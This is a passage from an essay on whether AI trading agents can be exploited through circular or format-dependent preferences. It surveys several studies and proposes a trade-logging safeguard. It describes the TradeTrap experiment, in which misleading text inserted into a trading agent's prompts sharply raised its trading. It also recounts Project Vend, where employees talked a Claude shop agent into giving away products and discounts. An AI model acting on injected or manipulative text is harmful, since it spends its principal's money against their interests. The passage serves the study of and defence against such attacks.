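Inconsistent beliefs allow Dutch books, but the standard money pump requires circular preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how common circular preferences are in 23 models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. For three events drawn at random, the chance of a circle fell as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A model that answered at random would produce circles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular.

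This is good evidence that large models mostly rank things in a consistent order, but weaker evidence that they can't be exploited, because a trader doesn't have to pick three items at random. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three events from 500, so even a rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 circles to look for. But many of them may depend on chance answers between events the model likes about equally, and nobody can trade most of these events.

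*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which covers 12 models choosing between investments, also found few circular preferences to exploit, because the models' rankings were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models also consistently rejected investments that were worse in every respect. Each investment had only an expected return and a level of risk, so ranking them was relatively easy. Irrelevant changes, such as moving an option to another place in the list or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could still change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. These changes reversed a choice only when the model was close to indifferent, so a trader could charge little for each swap.

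*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined whether the circles that do occur are just random errors. Seven open models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four sets: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a self-driving car might have to sacrifice. Suppose a model has one ranking and adds the same kind of independent noise to every item. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

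The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it switches between several rankings, each of them consistent. This is close to Goldstein's example. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, though for Gemma 4 31B one ranking was enough in three of the four sets.

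Breaking this rule doesn't necessarily make a model exploitable. If the model in the example above chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would break the rule but still usually choose A over B, B over C and A over C. To exploit it, a trader would need it to usually choose C over A. This is partly why Chawla and colleagues can find a lot of structured inconsistency while Mazeika and colleagues find few circular preferences. The studies also used different models and items.

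Counting circular preferences can also miss inconsistencies that cost money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The researchers asked for the most that person would pay for each option and, in a separate format, for the price change that would make two offers equally good. No single set of dollar values fitted both kinds of answer, even after they averaged repeated answers.

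Suppose an agent values flight X at 300 dollars and flight Y at 250 when asked about each separately, but values X at only 20 dollars more than Y when comparing them directly. It ranks X first both times, so its preferences aren't circular. But if the agent holds Y and relies on the separate values, it will pay 49 dollars to swap Y for X. If it then relies on the direct comparison, it will accept 21 dollars to swap X back for Y, and its customer will have lost 28 dollars. A trader who can choose the format of the question can therefore exploit an agent whose rankings never change.

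Consistency also depends on the instructions. Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods with almost perfect consistency. But he also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models chose considerably less consistently when given a persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. More recent work he cites found that models often broke the rules of expected utility, but less often when they reasoned for longer.

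A model might also repair a circle in its preferences if someone pointed it out. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test in which researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of resources it needs for a task, then ask whether it wants to change its preferences to remove a circle. The repair protects an agent only if later sessions have a record of it.

### Have agents lost money this way?

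There seems to be no public case of an outsider draining a working agent's account through a circle of trades. The nearest research result is a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. According to Andrews's summary, it shows that language models can be exploited with Dutch books built from their inconsistent probabilities and money pumps built from their circular preferences. A money pump is profitable if the model makes each trade that its stated preferences imply, but no published experiment seems to have shown whether an agent would still make the last trade when the earlier ones are in its transcript.

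Agents have lost money in simpler ways. In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude model managed a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes and giving some products away, and the shop lost money. This was a loss by the company's standard, but it wasn't a money pump. The agent didn't buy back what it had sold, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could make the same mistake if it cared too much about pleasing customers.

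In one episode that looks more like a broken plan, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. If the announcement was still in its transcript, the agent went back on its decision, but if the announcement had dropped out, the agent may not have known that it had made that decision.

*TradeTrap* (2025) tested what happens when an attacker can write part of a trading agent's prompts. The researchers inserted misleading text and left the market data and the agent's memory and holdings unchanged. In one case, the number of trades rose from 47 to 391, and the agent at times had almost all its money in a single investment. An agent that worked through fixed stages traded about as often as before but chose its trades less well. These experiments involved no real losses and no circle of trades, but they show that text alone can change what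 a trading agent does with its money, which the pump with two wordings requires.

The absence of money pumps in practice is weak evidence that agents can resist them. To run one, a trader needs an agent authorized to trade repeatedly, a way to reverse its preferences at will, and a gain on each round that exceeds the fees. Someone who can talk the same agent into a large discount has little reason to run a money pump.

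A principal can block most circular pumps with a short program that records every trade and refuses any that would leave the account with the same holdings as at some earlier point but less money. Unlike Thornley's policy, this rule requires no knowledge of the agent's preferences. It would sometimes block a reasonable trade, such as when the company sold a machine and later needed it back at a higher price, so a person would have to approve exceptions. It also wouldn't have prevented the losses at Anthropic's shop, which needed a minimum price for each product.
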